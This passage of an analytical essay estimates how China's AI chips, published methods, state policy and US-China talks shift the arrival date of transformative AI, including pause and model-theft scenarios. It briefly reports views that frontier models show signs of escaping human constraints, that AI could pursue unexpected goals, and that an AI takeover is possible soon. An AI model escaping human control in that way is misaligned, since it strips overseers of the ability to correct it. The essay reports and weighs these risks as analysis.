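to what a group can be expected to do at time t, where q is how useful the model is to the group and λ is the rate at which the group would otherwise get something as good. For a university with few alternatives, λ is small and the gain is large. For a company already ahead, it is close to zero.

Chinese publications can bring the arrival date forward because even the leader can use the more efficient training methods they describe. Nobody has measured what share of the world's yearly efficiency gains comes from these publications, but suppose it is a tenth, measured on a logarithmic scale. Without them, g would be about 12.5. A level of AI that is now five years away would then take about four months longer to reach, and a level one year away would take less than a month longer.

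Most of this would have happened without the state. DeepSeek published its best-known methods before it had any state investors, and companies have commercial reasons to release their work openly. Cheap Chinese models could slow progress at the frontier a little. 周力 sees them as a challenge to companies that earn high profits from closed models, and those profits help pay for the next training runs.

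### More chips for the world

Chinese chips could free foreign chips for developers elsewhere. Huawei's output in 2026 is just under 4% of Nvidia's. If every H100e that Huawei makes freed one for an American developer, the world's arrival date would come five days earlier, or two weeks earlier if only hardware improves. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes up to 18 million H100e. Relative to Nvidia's expected output in 2028, that would bring the date forward by three weeks to two months, or by less if Nvidia keeps growing.

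Even these small figures are probably too high. Export controls already stop Chinese companies from buying most of the best foreign chips, so a new Ascend often goes to a buyer that could not have bought one of those chips. Chips that Huawei builds with foreign memory also take memory that another chipmaker could have used.

Ordinary memory may be the more important contribution. If CXMT supplies more of the world's phones and computers, its Korean rivals can move more production to high-bandwidth memory, and some of the extra memory will go to Nvidia. No estimate of this effect seems to exist.

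### Short timelines

Forecast arrival dates for the most capable AI moved much earlier in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such AI would surely count as transformative.

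Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on evidence from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their calculations give arrival dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

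The speed of the revision is a reason for caution. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed its forecasts, and even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of such an acceleration by November. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that METR's finding concerns only the automation of AI research, and that AI superb at research might still struggle in fields where data are hard to collect. Tadepalli also thinks more compute for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. Other observers' views vary widely. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but it also finds many skeptics.

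An acceleration of 1.7 times raises g from 15 to about 100. A 25-fold shortage of compute then delays the follower by only eight months, if it learns every new method immediately. A follower that shares none of the acceleration falls about five months further behind each year. Secrecy and theft therefore matter more as AI takes over the research.

If the shortest forecasts are right, most of the mobilization will come too late to affect the arrival date. A student who starts university in 2026 will graduate in 2030, the year Huawei plans its first AI processor with stacked logic. If the 35–65% range is right, programs that mature after 2030 have at most a 35–65% chance of affecting the first arrival, and less after accounting for the chance that it happens in 2028 or 2029.

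### China in "AI 2027"

The state could quickly pool existing chips. This step is central to the account of China in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario written at the AI Futures Project. In mid-2026, the fictional China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its best developer, DeepCent, trails the American leader by about six months. The Chinese leadership then nationalizes AI research and concentrates chips at a huge site beside a nuclear power plant. In early 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American model.

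China's real share of compute and its real lag are both close to the starting figures. But Beijing has not nationalized AI research, and the country's chips are still spread among many companies and sites. If the best Chinese developer went from a tenth of the country's compute to half, it would have five times as much. That would save 7 months or more according to the formula, even with no new chips.

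Pooling would have serious drawbacks. Other Chinese companies would lose the chips they use to serve customers and train competing models, and Beijing could not move the chips those companies rent abroad. Beijing would also have to choose one winner in an industry where the lead has changed hands repeatedly. It has shown little sign of planning to pool chips.

The scenario's dates deserve less confidence than its account of China. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July 2026. At 65%, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. By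 contrast, their November estimate of AI's effect on research is five months ahead of the scenario.

### Long timelines

If transformative AI arrives in 2040, China's slow investments have time to produce results, though the chip gap will widen first. Epoch AI expects the on-paper difference between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips to grow from about 7-fold in 2026 to 17.5-fold in 2027. It expects no Huawei Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, a 2024 chip, before late 2028. But Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometer-class process by 2031, by stacking transistors rather than printing them all in one layer.

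Chinese factories already appear to be buying the equipment for stacking two layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Export controls cover more of the tools for improving yields and adding a third layer, which the 2031 target requires.

Electricity could also start to favor China. The research firm Gartner expects the world's data centers to use 26% more electricity in 2026 than in 2025, according to 周力, and China can add power plants quickly. If its processors reach rough parity in the mid-2030s and power shortages hold back its competitors, China could realistically arrive first.

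All this matters for the first arrival only if the leader can still be caught by then. An American company whose AI systems do research and keep improving themselves might have built a lead that no number of chips could close. But on Tadepalli's argument, if progress depends on collecting data from factories, hospitals and laboratories, the leader could be stuck for years, and a country that has put AI to work throughout its economy might have an advantage. In that case, AI Plus would have shortened China's timeline more than its planners intended.

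### Could the Chinese state become a brake?

China's government has begun to treat loss of control over AI as a serious risk. Its third AI safety framework, published in September 2026, names it explicitly, as the governance specialist Nicolas Miailhe points out in The Paper's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026). In November its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of a system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

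The strongest warning came on 16 November from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), published under the pen name Qing Yuan, says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals people did not expect and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative.

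The essay's recommendations include red lines and keeping AI under human control, but also room for industry to experiment. It does not ask anyone to slow down. *Qiushi*'s digest of the essay proposes that countries start cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Some readers may also take the essay as the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

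A law that required safety tests before release would mostly delay products. It would slow frontier development only if it also limited training or internal use, and Beijing has announced no such limit. The government's limits on foreign chips have so far probably slowed Chinese AI more than its safety rules have.

Talks with Washington have not restricted development either. Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel and to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two countries plan to share testing methods and warn each other directly of serious incidents.

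On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they also agreed people should always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) announces a joint action plan for "strategic stability", which could eventually include AI. So far, the talks have created a way to communicate in a crisis but have not limited which AI models either country can train.

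### What would an American slowdown achieve?

Chinese capability limits how much time the United States could gain by slowing down alone. Suppose every developer outside China pauses for s months while Chinese developers, who are L months behind, carry on at the same speed. The world's date then moves back by

delay = min(s, L)

If Chinese developers are three to eight months behind, a 12-month pause would delay transformative AI by only that long, because a Chinese developer would build it before the pause ended.

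Chinese developers would probably slow down, however, because they would have no new American models to learn from. In the rough model of software progress from the last section, a developer with a seventh of its rival's compute advances 42% as fast when working alone. Closing a gap of 3 to 8 months would then take 7 to 19 months, so the same pause would delay the arrival date by 7 to 12 months.

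The mobilization could affect the world's date most if American developers pause. Suppose the state has cut China's lag from ten months to six, and Chinese developers keep their speed. If American developers never pause, the world's date is the same either way. If they pause for a year, transformative AI is delayed by six months instead of ten, so the mobilization has brought it forward by four months. More domestic chips would have a similar effect by letting Chinese developers advance faster on their own.

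Theft could remove the lead. In Commey's model, the rates at which a country could gain a capability by independent routes add up. If developing an AI model and stealing one would each take two years on average, the average wait for whichever comes first is one year. Slowing one route therefore delays the capability much less if another stays open.

A company whose best model is stolen loses the lead it could have used to work on safety. Lifland and colleagues treat the risk of theft as a reason to pause before anyone trains a superhuman AI researcher, since China can't steal a model that hasn't been trained. Harjas similarly argues that American companies should not develop more capable models until they can keep out government hackers. He points out that a security startup broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employee accounts.

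A joint slowdown would avoid this problem, because if both countries paused for a year, the world's arrival date would move back a full year. Miailhe doubts that either country will slow down unless the other does, and suggests starting with shared monitoring of incidents. Compliance would be hard to check, because satellites can find a large data center but can't show what its chips are doing. If Jared Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's training runs are typical, about 32,000 H100s could train a frontier model in 90 days. Huawei's campus at Horinger already has more than twice that much computing power. Each country would have to let the other monitor activity inside its data centers, and neither government has announced such an arrangement.
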